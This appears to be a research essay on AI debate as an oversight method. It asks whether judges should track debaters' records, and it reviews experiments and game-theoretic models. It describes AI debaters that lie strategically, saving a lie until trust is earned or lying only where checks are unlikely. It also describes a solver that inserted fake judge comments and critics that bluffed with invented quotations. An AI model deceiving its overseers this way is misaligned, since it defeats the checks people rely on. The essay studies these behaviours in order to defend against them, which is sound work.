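The 2023 debates between people come closest to long-term use, because the same people debated and judged between February and August. Debaters argued about science fiction stories the judge had not read, and could show the judge short quotations. Before participants learned who else had taken part in a debate, Michael and colleagues asked them to guess. Twelve participants came from one university debate team, so some may have recognised each other's style. The researchers did not report how often the guesses were right, so it is unclear how anonymous the debates were.

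Judges carried lessons about debaters in general from one debate to the next. They learned the right answer after each debate and attended regular group sessions about debates that had gone wrong. One lesson was not to believe a debater just because it engaged with the judge. Another was to ask a consultant to quote parts of the story it had not yet mentioned.

Judges usually ruled against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, though nobody had told them to. This sometimes led them to the wrong answer. In 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater defending the right answer had made a false statement that was exposed. At least one debater did this on purpose, thinking it would help.

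Michael and colleagues published no analysis of whether judges improved over the months, and their schedule would make such an analysis hard to interpret. They introduced consultancy only in June, when many judges had practised on debates but none on consultancy. Part of the 10-point gap in accuracy between the two may therefore reflect judges' unfamiliarity with consultancy. The gap was still statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.049), after the researchers adjusted for differences between judges.

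In 91% of these debates, the judge started out nearly neutral, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. A judge who knew the debaters' records might start at 90% or 99%, and would then have less to gain from further debate under the experiment's scoring rule. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 points for each extra round it asked for. Learning the answer for certain would gain a judge 1 point on average if it started at 50%, 0.47 points if it started at 90%, and only 0.08 points if it started at 99%. A judge who started at 99% would therefore lose more by asking for two extra rounds, 0.1 points, than it could expect to gain from them.

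A judge with limited time therefore has a good reason to stop early when it trusts one of the debaters, possibly before the opponent has exposed any flaws in that debater's argument. Even the neutral judges often stopped too soon. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had decided after a single round.

### A judge that nearly always agreed

Language models can be far too trusting as judges even when they know nothing about a debater's past. In Michael's talk, a judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time, although the consultant was wrong in half of the cases. That judge could be right at most about 60% of the time, and only if it never rejected a correct answer.

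In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever is talking to it. Their own judge, GPT-4 Turbo, initially sided with the consultant 72% of the time. After they trained it further on human verdicts from earlier experiments, its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. They then trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates against copies of itself and, separately, to persuade the judge as a consultant.

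The retrained judge distrusted the new consultant at first and sided with it only 36% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues suspect this was because the judge had learned from transcripts of human and GPT-4 consultants, although the new consultant may simply have argued less well. If they are right, the judge's training affected its trust in a speaker it had never met, an effect that no stored record would have shown.

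With more training, the consultant convinced the judge 50% of the time, but the judge became no more accurate. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Most of debate's advantage over consultancy came from hearing both sides, however, and little came from the debaters answering each other:

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
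| Two consultants for opposite answers, read together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were as accurate in debates with no chance to reply as in those with a second round. This matters because trust in the set-up depends on objections changing the judge's mind. They could not tell whether the debaters refuted each other badly or the judge ignored good refutations. Larger models might be better at both making refutations and judging them.

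The consultants also learned what worked on the particular judge used in their training. Arnesen and colleagues showed the same arguments to an untrained GPT-4o judge and compared each model version's win rates with the two judges. The win rates had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. A model that faces the same judge many times can therefore gain an advantage even if the judge remembers nothing.

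### People who judged only once

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, each person judged only one debate so that earlier debates could not affect their judgment. The experiments produced 507 human judgments about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants first chose between a true statement and a false one. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or a conversation with a single consultant, and chose again.

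Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The judges who read debates started about 10 points lower, so comparing the two changes probably exaggerates debate's advantage.

The researchers also tested whether a changed belief carries over to a related question. For example, someone might believe that supersonic airliners never existed and read a debate about US policy towards them in the 1970s. The researchers would then ask that person whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If beliefs carry over, a lie in one debate could distort later verdicts even when the judge has no particular trust in the debater who told it.

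Accuracy on the related questions was 58.4% after the debate, compared with 50.6% on the original questions beforehand. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over, but the evidence is weak. The 95% confidence interval, 49% to 67%, includes the accuracy expected from guessing. People also answered the related question straight after reading the debate, so the result can't show whether a changed belief would last until another debate.

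Debate's effect on accuracy varied a great deal between model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of the small open model Gemma 3 4B from 72% to 48%. In other tests, the researchers gave judges a false general belief in their prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 4% to 20%.

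These results suggest that a misleading account of a debater's record, given to a model judge as text at the start of its prompt, might outweigh everything in the debate. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers told judges to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. A judge given a record would receive information without being told to play a part.

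### Checking a claim or taking it on trust

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) directly examined whether judges check what debaters tell them. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, a second copy of that model acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic was free to agree with the solution, so its track record would have been informative.

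The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, giving both equal weight. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict to see how often it had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked for itself in consultancy | Judge checked for itself in debate |
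|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. The last two gains were too small to distinguish from zero.

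In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judges checked less once a critic had spoken and tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were a witness's testimony. The critics in these pairings were also no better than the judges at spotting wrong solutions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of poor checking from that of a weak critic.

A debater's record matters most to a judge who relies on testimony, because the debater's reliability is then nearly the only evidence the judge has. Such a judge is also the easiest to deceive with a lie that the debater saves until it has earned trust. The judges who checked claims themselves needed a record less, but they worked on problems whose solutions they could test. They might also have had to rely on testimony if asked about a long document they hadn't read.

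In the pairings where debate helped, debates with only opening speeches led to the same verdict as full debates 94–99% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues also found that refutation had only a small benefit, although neither experiment involved a debater who was using an established reputation to get a lie believed.

### When only the debater learns

Training gives a debater thousands of chances to learn about its judge. Kenton and colleagues kept their judge frozen, but its behavior still changed as training went on. When the model solving the mathematics problems had no critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver had learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%.

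With a critic present, the judge kept working through solutions step by step. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it with the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, instead of falling as it did without a critic.

The critic also went from often conceding that a solution was correct early in training to rarely doing so later, even when instructed to. A judge who had tracked the critic's early record would have learned that its objections usually pointed to real mistakes, and would have trusted its later objections too much. A critic's record can go out of date like this even if the critic never planned to exploit the judge's trust.

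Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic then learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. These bluffs easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply helped the judge considerably, so a rebuttal may help more against a bluffing opponent than the experiments by Elasky and Arnesen suggest.

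In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Wrong answers tended to lose, so training overrode the instruction, and the solver ended up about as accurate as one that was never given it. This is good evidence that rewarding each debate separately can remove lies that lose debates. It is much weaker evidence about lies saved until after training, since a debater that tells the truth throughout training loses no reward for planning to lie later. Kenton and colleagues describe their test as relatively mild and leave learned misaligned behaviour to future work.

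### Arguing against one's own beliefs

A debater telling a saved lie must argue for a claim it believes is false. If this made its arguments noticeably worse, judges would have some protection that didn't depend on the debater's record. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested four models on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They first asked each model for its view several times and in different words, and kept only the questions on which all four gave consistent answers. The models then debated both sides before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

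All four models were more persuasive when they defended the view they had given beforehand. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those that models made against their own views as clearer and more relevant. A judge who treated poor arguments as a sign of lying would therefore probably be misled.

The advantage in persuasion may also have little to do with sincerity. The judge chose the same side on a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. If the debaters mostly shared the judge's opinions, defending their own view often meant defending the side the judge already favoured. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment measured sincerity and not truthfulness.

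When Carro and colleagues told a model that the judge's outlook conflicted with its own view, it often chose to defend the side the judge would prefer. A debater that chooses sides this way could have an excellent record with one judge and a poor one with another.

### Scoring debaters on their past answers

None of the judges in these experiments saw a score for the debater's earlier answers. Systems that compute such scores, like MiniRep and CortexDebate, are mostly for groups of models that pool their answers. The nearest equivalent in debate is a test that Elasky and colleagues propose running before anyone relies on a critic. The developer gives the critic and the judge solutions already known to be correct or incorrect, and uses debate only if the critic is better than the judge at telling which are which.

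This score would have predicted the results in all five pairings. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic scored slightly below the judge in one and only 0.7 points above it in the other. Where debate worked, the critic scored clearly higher than the judge, and a judge who heard the critic finished within 3 points of the critic's score. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge. The score also measures ability rather than honesty, so a critic planning to lie later could get full marks.

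Another approach weights each participant's opinion by their current confidence instead of their past accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* applied this to groups of human judges. After debate, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence, and from 43.1% to 62.5% with equal votes. Both gains are 19.4 points, so weighting did not increase the improvement from debate.

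A judge can also score the claim itself. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a review in which a person checks randomly chosen parts of a claim and accepts it after enough of them pass. Suppose an AI system says a conference schedule has no conflicts, and any schedule bad enough to matter would break at least one requirement in twenty. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, such a schedule has less than a 5% chance of passing 59 random checks. This holds however honest the system has been, because the reviewer is checking the current claim. Fifty-nine true claims in earlier debates would give no such guarantee. But many claims don't divide into parts that a person can check.

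### The missing experiment

No debate experiment has combined debaters who keep the same names across debates, a judge who knows their records, and one debate that matters more than the rest. Researchers could run such an experiment with existing methods.

Each series might contain twenty routine debates worth one point each and a decisive debate worth a hundred. The debaters would keep the same names and weights throughout a series and choose their own answers. The judge would learn the correct answer after each debate. Before every debate, the researchers would ask the debater a neutral question to check that it knew the right answer, as in the customer-service experiments. They would also use each question in a routine debate in some series and in the decisive debate in others. Otherwise, debaters might lie more in the decisive debate only because its question was harder.

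The main comparison would vary what the judge knows and how the developer rewards the debater:

| | Judge has no record | Judge has the debaters' records |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for each debate separately | Debater lies whenever a lie is likely to win | Debater starts lying once its record makes a lie likely to win |
| Reward for total points over the series | Debater lies whenever a lie is likely to win | Debater may give up a winning lie to build trust for the decisive debate |

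These predictions assume debaters that care only about their reward. A debater that was saving a lie for the decisive debate would turn down chances to lie in routine debates and then lie in the decisive one, mainly when the judge has its record and it is rewarded for the whole series. If a debater lied more in the decisive debate even when the judge had no record of it, it would be responding to the stakes rather than exploiting trust.

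A debater may change its arguments when it knows that the judge has its record, so measuring the record's effect on the judge would require a separate test. Researchers could show the same transcript of a decisive debate to some judges with the true records, to others with no records, and to others with the two debaters' records swapped. Any difference in verdicts would come from the records. Researchers would need about 260 judges for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 84% to 74% at the usual 5% significance level. This seems practical, since the October 2026 experiments collected 507 human judgments.

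Having people judge every debate in a series would be much harder. Each combination of reward and record would need about 5,500 debates (260 series of 21), while Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies in about six months. Models could judge the full series. For people, a shorter series might be enough, since four conversations changed how much participants trusted an AI adviser in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

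The researchers should also instruct some debaters to tell the truth until the decisive debate and then lie. This would show whether the strategy benefits a debater, even if none discovers it through training. Without this comparison, it would be hard to interpret a result in which no trained debater used the strategy, because the debaters might have stopped exploring too early, like the game-playing agents that Ashcraft and colleagues trained.

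Finally, the instructed liars should face an honest newcomer in some series and no opponent in others. If their records helped them only when they had no opponent, debate would already provide much of the protection a judge needs. If they also beat honest newcomers more often when the judge could see their records, giving the judge a memory would have made the decisive debate less safe.

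## How a judge could use a debater's record

Until somebody runs such an experiment, we can compare rules for using a record in the two-debate example. Half of the debaters are honest, the routine debate has weight 1 and the decisive debate has weight 5. As before, a judge whose doubt is d loses d² if the claim is true or (1 − d)² if it is false, multiplied by the debate's weight, and a liar gains whatever the judge loses.

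### Four ways to face the same two debates

A judge with no memory treats every debater as new. Liars gain nothing from a clean record, so they lie in both debates, and half of all claims are false. The judge sets d at ½ and loses a quarter of each debate's weight, for a total loss of (1 + 5)/4 = 1.50.

A naive judge remembers the routine debate but assumes that liars lie half the time in every debate, like the coarse receivers in Ettinger and Jehiel's theory, so its doubt in the routine debate is 1/4. If the routine claim proves true, the judge gives the debater a two-thirds chance of being honest, and its doubt in the decisive debate falls to 1/6. A liar who waits until the decisive debate to lie earns (1/4)² + 5 × (5/6)² = 3.53, while one who lies in the routine debate earns 1.81, so every liar waits. With an honest debater, the judge loses (1/4)² + 5 × (1/6)² = 0.20. The judge's average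 loss is 1.87.

A wary judge expects that a liar may save its lies for the decisive debate. It therefore uses the equilibrium levels of doubt worked out earlier, which are 18% in the routine debate and 39% in the decisive one if the debater's record is clean. The judge loses 1.91 when the debater is a liar and 0.78 when the debater is honest, or 1.35 on average.

Finally, suppose the judge is wary and the debater can't tell which debate is decisive, because both orders are equally likely. Each debate then has an expected weight of 3 for the liar, so it treats them as equally important. Only 32% of liars wait. The judge's doubt is 34% in the first debate and 24% in the second.

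| Judge | Loss to a liar | Loss with an honest debater | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Naive | 3.53 | 0.20 | 1.87 |
| Wary | 1.91 | 0.78 | 1.35 |
| Wary, and the debater can't recognise the decisive debate | 2.06 | 0.52 | 1.29 |

So memory helps only a judge who allows for the possibility that a debater is saving a lie for later, and even then it helps modestly. A judge who knew which debaters were honest would lose 0.75 on average, and the wary judge gets only a fifth of the way from 1.50 to that figure.

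The wary judge's levels of doubt keep its average loss to 1.35 whatever liars do. Because a liar gains exactly what the judge loses, no other rule based on the record alone can guarantee a smaller loss, even if the judge announces it in advance. Any further improvement would require changing the debates or what the judge can find out.

Concealing which debate is decisive is one such change. The last row of the table slightly misstates its value, since the order of the debates also changed. If the order were random but visible, the wary judge would lose 1.37, so concealment reduces its loss by about 0.08. The naive judge's loss falls much more, from 1.78 to 1.35, because liars now do better by lying first. Concealment would therefore be most useful where judges are least careful, but it is hard to achieve, since a debater can often guess the stakes from the question.

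### Checking the decisive debate

If somebody independently establishes the truth before the verdict in 80% of decisive debates, and the debater can't predict which ones, a lie can help the liar and harm the judge only in the other 20%. The effective weight of a decisive debate therefore falls from 5 to 1, and the share of liars who wait falls from 63% to about 32%.

| Judge | Average loss with no checks | With half of decisive debates checked | With 80% checked |
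|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Naive | 1.87 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Wary | 1.35 | 0.76 | 0.43 |

Checking debates reduces the loss far more than keeping a record does, and it also makes keeping a record safer. Once somebody checks more than about two thirds of decisive debates, the naive judge does better with a record than without one. When somebody checks more than about 78% of them, liars facing this judge also do better by lying early.

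These checks need to favour decisive debates. Checking 80% of all debates would shrink every loss by 80%, but the decisive debate would still matter five times as much as the routine one, and 63% of liars would still wait. Checking 80% of routine debates and no decisive ones would raise the share who wait to 87%, and the wary judge would still lose 1.26.

But people would use debate mainly where they can't easily check the answer. Independent checking might mean repeating an experiment or having a second team redo an analysis. That would be too expensive for thousands of routine questions, but perhaps not for the few that matter most.

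### Hiding who is speaking

A judge who can't recognise debaters is in the same position as the judge with no memory. In the example, hiding identities leaves a wary judge 0.15 worse off and a naive one 0.37 better off. Most receivers in the Paris experiment didn't turn cautious before the important period, so there is a reasonable argument for hiding identities by default.

Labels can distort how language models weigh an argument. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied groups of five copies of one model that answered questions and then revised their answers. Each copy saw its own previous answer, labelled as its own, and another copy's answer, labelled as a peer's. When the two answers differed, the researchers compared how often the model switched to the peer's answer with how often it kept its own. For one version of Alibaba's Qwen model on a general-knowledge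 test, the difference between these rates was 0.608 with the labels and 0.024 without them.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of belief in which each answer counts as evidence, weighted by whose answer it is. Removing the labels makes the weights equal. No useful information was lost in their experiment, because every agent was a copy of the same model and the labels didn't indicate who was more likely to be right. An accurate record does help predict this, so a judge who could use it properly would lose useful information by hiding it.

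Removing names may do little to hide which model is debating. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) describes a classifier that identified, with about 87% accuracy, whether a review came from human authors or from one of six language models. Simple word counts worked as well as a more elaborate measure of style. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports very high accuracy in identifying which model wrote a text, using ordinary text-analysis models with some further training. According to *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), earlier work considered removing names from prompts sufficient as long as no classifier existed to identify the models. The paper provides such a classifier for models playing assigned roles in political analysis.

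These classifiers were built to identify writers, and a judge who isn't trying to identify anyone may do much worse. But a judge model that learned to favour a style in training would have the disadvantages of both policies, because it would favour one debater and there would be no written record to correct. Rewriting both debaters' speeches in one style might help, but it could alter the arguments.

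Hiding debaters' identities from the judge also removes their incentive to protect their reputations with that judge. The developer can restore some of that incentive by keeping its own record of each debater and retraining or withdrawing those that lie. The judge then never gives a debater extra credit for its past, but a debater trying to stay in use still has a reason not to lie.

### Raising the stakes gradually

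Saving the lie benefits the debater in the example because one debate has more weight than the other. If the judge could divide the same total weight into equal debates, it would lose less. The wary judge loses 1.29 with two debates of weight 3, 1.12 with three of weight 2, and 0.94 with six of weight 1. A judge with no memory loses 1.50 in every case.

Economists have studied how quickly stakes can rise when they must eventually become large. In a loan model by Sobel, a lender who doesn't know whether a borrower is a friend or an enemy makes larger and larger loans. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson considers partners who are uncertain about each other. Two trustworthy partners can cooperate if they start small enough, however pessimistic they were at first.

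The limit on growth is easiest to see in Kreps (2018), in *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*. Alice decides how much to rely on Bob in each period. An "evil" Bob loses 1 whenever he treats her well and gains B when he betrays her, both multiplied by the scale of their dealings, and she never deals with him again after a betrayal. He is indifferent between betraying her now and waiting one more period if

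next period's scale / this period's scale = (B + 1) / (δB),

where δ is his discount factor. With B = 3 and δ = 0.9, the scale can grow by up to 48% per period. If it grows faster, he waits.

Suppose Alice gains 1 in each period that Bob treats her well and loses 7 if he betrays her, and she thinks the two kinds of Bob are equally likely. Her best plan starts at 21% of full scale and reaches full scale after four increases. Her expected payoff is more than double what she would get by starting at full scale, because an evil Bob has no reason to delay his betrayal and she loses much less when it comes.

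This Bob dislikes behaving well, as Ettinger and Jehiel's liar does. A debater that benefits from staying in use is much harder to expose. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) studies an agent that earns something from every period of cooperation. Suppose cooperation earns 1 per period and betrayal earns 12 once, with both payoffs again multiplied by the stakes and δ = 0.9. Cooperating forever at constant stakes is worth only 10, so this agent will betray at some point. But it also earns something while it waits, so it will keep waiting if the stakes grow by more than about 1.9% per period. At that rate, increasing the stakes a hundredfold takes about 250 periods, compared with 12 for the Bob in the previous example.

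The judge must also keep to the plan. Once Bob passes the first test at 21% of full scale, Alice concludes that he is good and wants to go straight to full scale. An evil Bob who expected this would pass the test and wait for full scale. Kreps suggests that someone who deals with many Bobs could keep to such plans to protect her own reputation, and a developer with many debaters might do the same. In Hua and Watson's model, the principal can revise the plan, but the stakes still start small and rise gradually, whatever the mix of good and bad agents.

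Raising the stakes quickly can instead delay betrayal. In the model by Atakan and colleagues, where the receiver may be biased, each decision is 4b² times as important as the one before, where b is the size of the possible bias. With b = 1, the stakes quadruple each time, which makes the future valuable enough for a biased receiver to keep behaving well for now. That suits parties who benefit from every period of good behaviour, but a judge mainly worried about one terrible decision should raise the stakes slowly so that the betrayal comes early.

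Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, tested whether starting small is worth the delay. Participants repeatedly chose whether to trust a partner. In some versions they could trust at any of three levels, and in others only fully. The lower levels raised the pair's joint earnings in only one of four comparisons, in which trust earned relatively little and three of the eight possible partners were computers that always betrayed. In the other comparisons, most people were willing to trust fully, and the lower levels either made no difference to joint earnings or reduced them. Kartal and colleagues find that in theory the trusting side never does worse when the lower levels are available, so the loss falls on trustworthy partners and on what the pair produces together. For AI debate, that loss would be useful work that honest debaters could have done sooner.

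All of this assumes that someone can choose the stakes of each debate. A developer can hold back important questions until a debater has answered moderately important ones. But for a question such as whether a new AI system is safe to run unsupervised, there may be no similar question a hundredth as important, and the developer may need an answer before 250 debates can be held.

### Separate records by subject

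A judge could also keep separate records for a debater's claims in different fields, such as medicine and software. The review *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly suggests that expressions of confidence should rest on evidence from the task at hand and on demonstrated performance. Separate records might matter because a debater's work in one field can be a poor guide to its work in another, as GPT-6 Astra's capabilities research was to its safety research.

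Keeping a separate record for each subject also stops a debater from earning trust on easy subjects and exploiting it on a difficult one. If the decisive debate is on a new subject, the judge has no record that could inflate their trust in the debater.

Keeping a separate record for each subject leaves less evidence in each one. In the earlier example with q = 0.9, fifty clean debates made the judge 99.5% sure of a debater's honesty. If those debates are divided equally among five subjects, each record has ten, and a judge who looks at only one record is just 74% sure. Somebody also has to decide where to draw the lines between subjects, and a debater might present a question as belonging to the subject where its record is best.

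The same review mentions a distinction between beliefs about a partner's competence and its willingness to cooperate. Competence probably varies by subject, so a debater's honest mistakes about medicine are weak evidence of how well it knows software. But a deliberate lie shows that the debater is willing to deceive the judge. A sensible rule would let true claims build trust mainly within their own subject but count a proven lie against the debater in every subject. The judge would need some way to tell lies from mistakes, such as asking a neutral question beforehand, as in the customer-service experiments.

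It may be more important to divide a debater's record by stakes than by subject. A strategic liar decides whether to lie based on the stakes, so fifty debates about minor software bugs with no detected lies are poor evidence of how it will behave in a decisive debate on software. A judge could keep a separate record for important debates, although it would be short.

### Letting the record direct the checks

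Another policy is to give the record to an auditor instead of the judge. The auditor uses it to choose which claims to investigate, and the judge decides each debate on the arguments and the auditor's findings. An honest newcomer then doesn't have to overcome its opponent's reputation, and a debater can't use past honesty to make the judge believe an unsupported claim.

A debater could still use past honesty to avoid being checked. Suppose the auditor checks 80% of a new debater's important claims but only 20% of those from a debater with a clean record. A debater that builds a clean record before lying raises the chance that its lie escapes checking from 20% to 80%. It therefore still benefits from waiting to lie, even though the judge never saw the record.

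In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, simulated customers looked up the rules less readily when they trusted the agent, and caught far fewer of its lies. The result doesn't seem to depend on which model graded the conversations. When the researchers had other models regrade a sample, every model's grades showed that lies succeeded more often and customers caught fewer of them as trust increased, though the exact rates varied.

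In the economic model of *Monitoring and Reputation*, borrowers usually build their first record on loans from a bank that monitors them. But even highly rated borrowers need monitoring when interest rates are high or future profits look poor, because a good reputation is then worth less to them. Similarly, a debater's reputation gives little protection against lying when one lie could gain the debater more than all its future debates. The auditor should therefore set a minimum rate of checking according to the stakes, apply it even to debaters with clean records, and use the record only to add checks for those with suspicious histories.

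This works only if the auditor is separate from the judge, because a judge who learned that the auditor had singled out a debater for extra checks could guess what that debater's record looked like. Leaving the record out of the verdict also makes the judge slightly less accurate. In the example, with 80% of decisive debates checked, a judge who ignores the record loses 0.50, while a wary judge who uses it loses 0.43. That difference is small enough to accept if nobody is sure how wary the judge is.

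### Finding out who told the truth

Every record depends on somebody learning the truth after the debate. Sometimes the outcome shows whether a claim was true, such as a claim that a passport will arrive within two weeks. For other claims, the developer could pay for a slower, more thorough investigation. It could also include questions whose answers it already knows, although a debater might recognise these as tests.

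A debater's record of wins is a poor substitute for a record of its accuracy, because a lie that deceived the judge counts in the liar's favour. The trust score in *CortexDebate* has a similar problem. It multiplies measures of competence, reliability and disagreement with the other agent, then divides by a measure of self-interest. The reliability term reflects only past confidence, so a debater that was confident but wrong could score higher than one that was right but hesitant.

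A debater's record helps the judge even if only some past claims are checked. Suppose somebody investigates a random half of routine debates before the decisive one, and the judge knows which claims they investigated. The wary judge's average loss rises only from 1.35 to 1.39, so about three quarters of the record's benefit remains. If they investigate one routine debate in five, the average loss is 1.43 and a little under half of the benefit remains. If the truth emerges only after the decisive debate, it is too late for the judge to use, and the average loss is back to 1.50.

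The investigator has to choose these debates at random, and the debater must not know in advance which ones. In practice, people will learn the truth most often about claims that are easy to verify. A debater that can recognise such claims could build a spotless record by telling the truth about them and lying whenever it expects nobody to find out.
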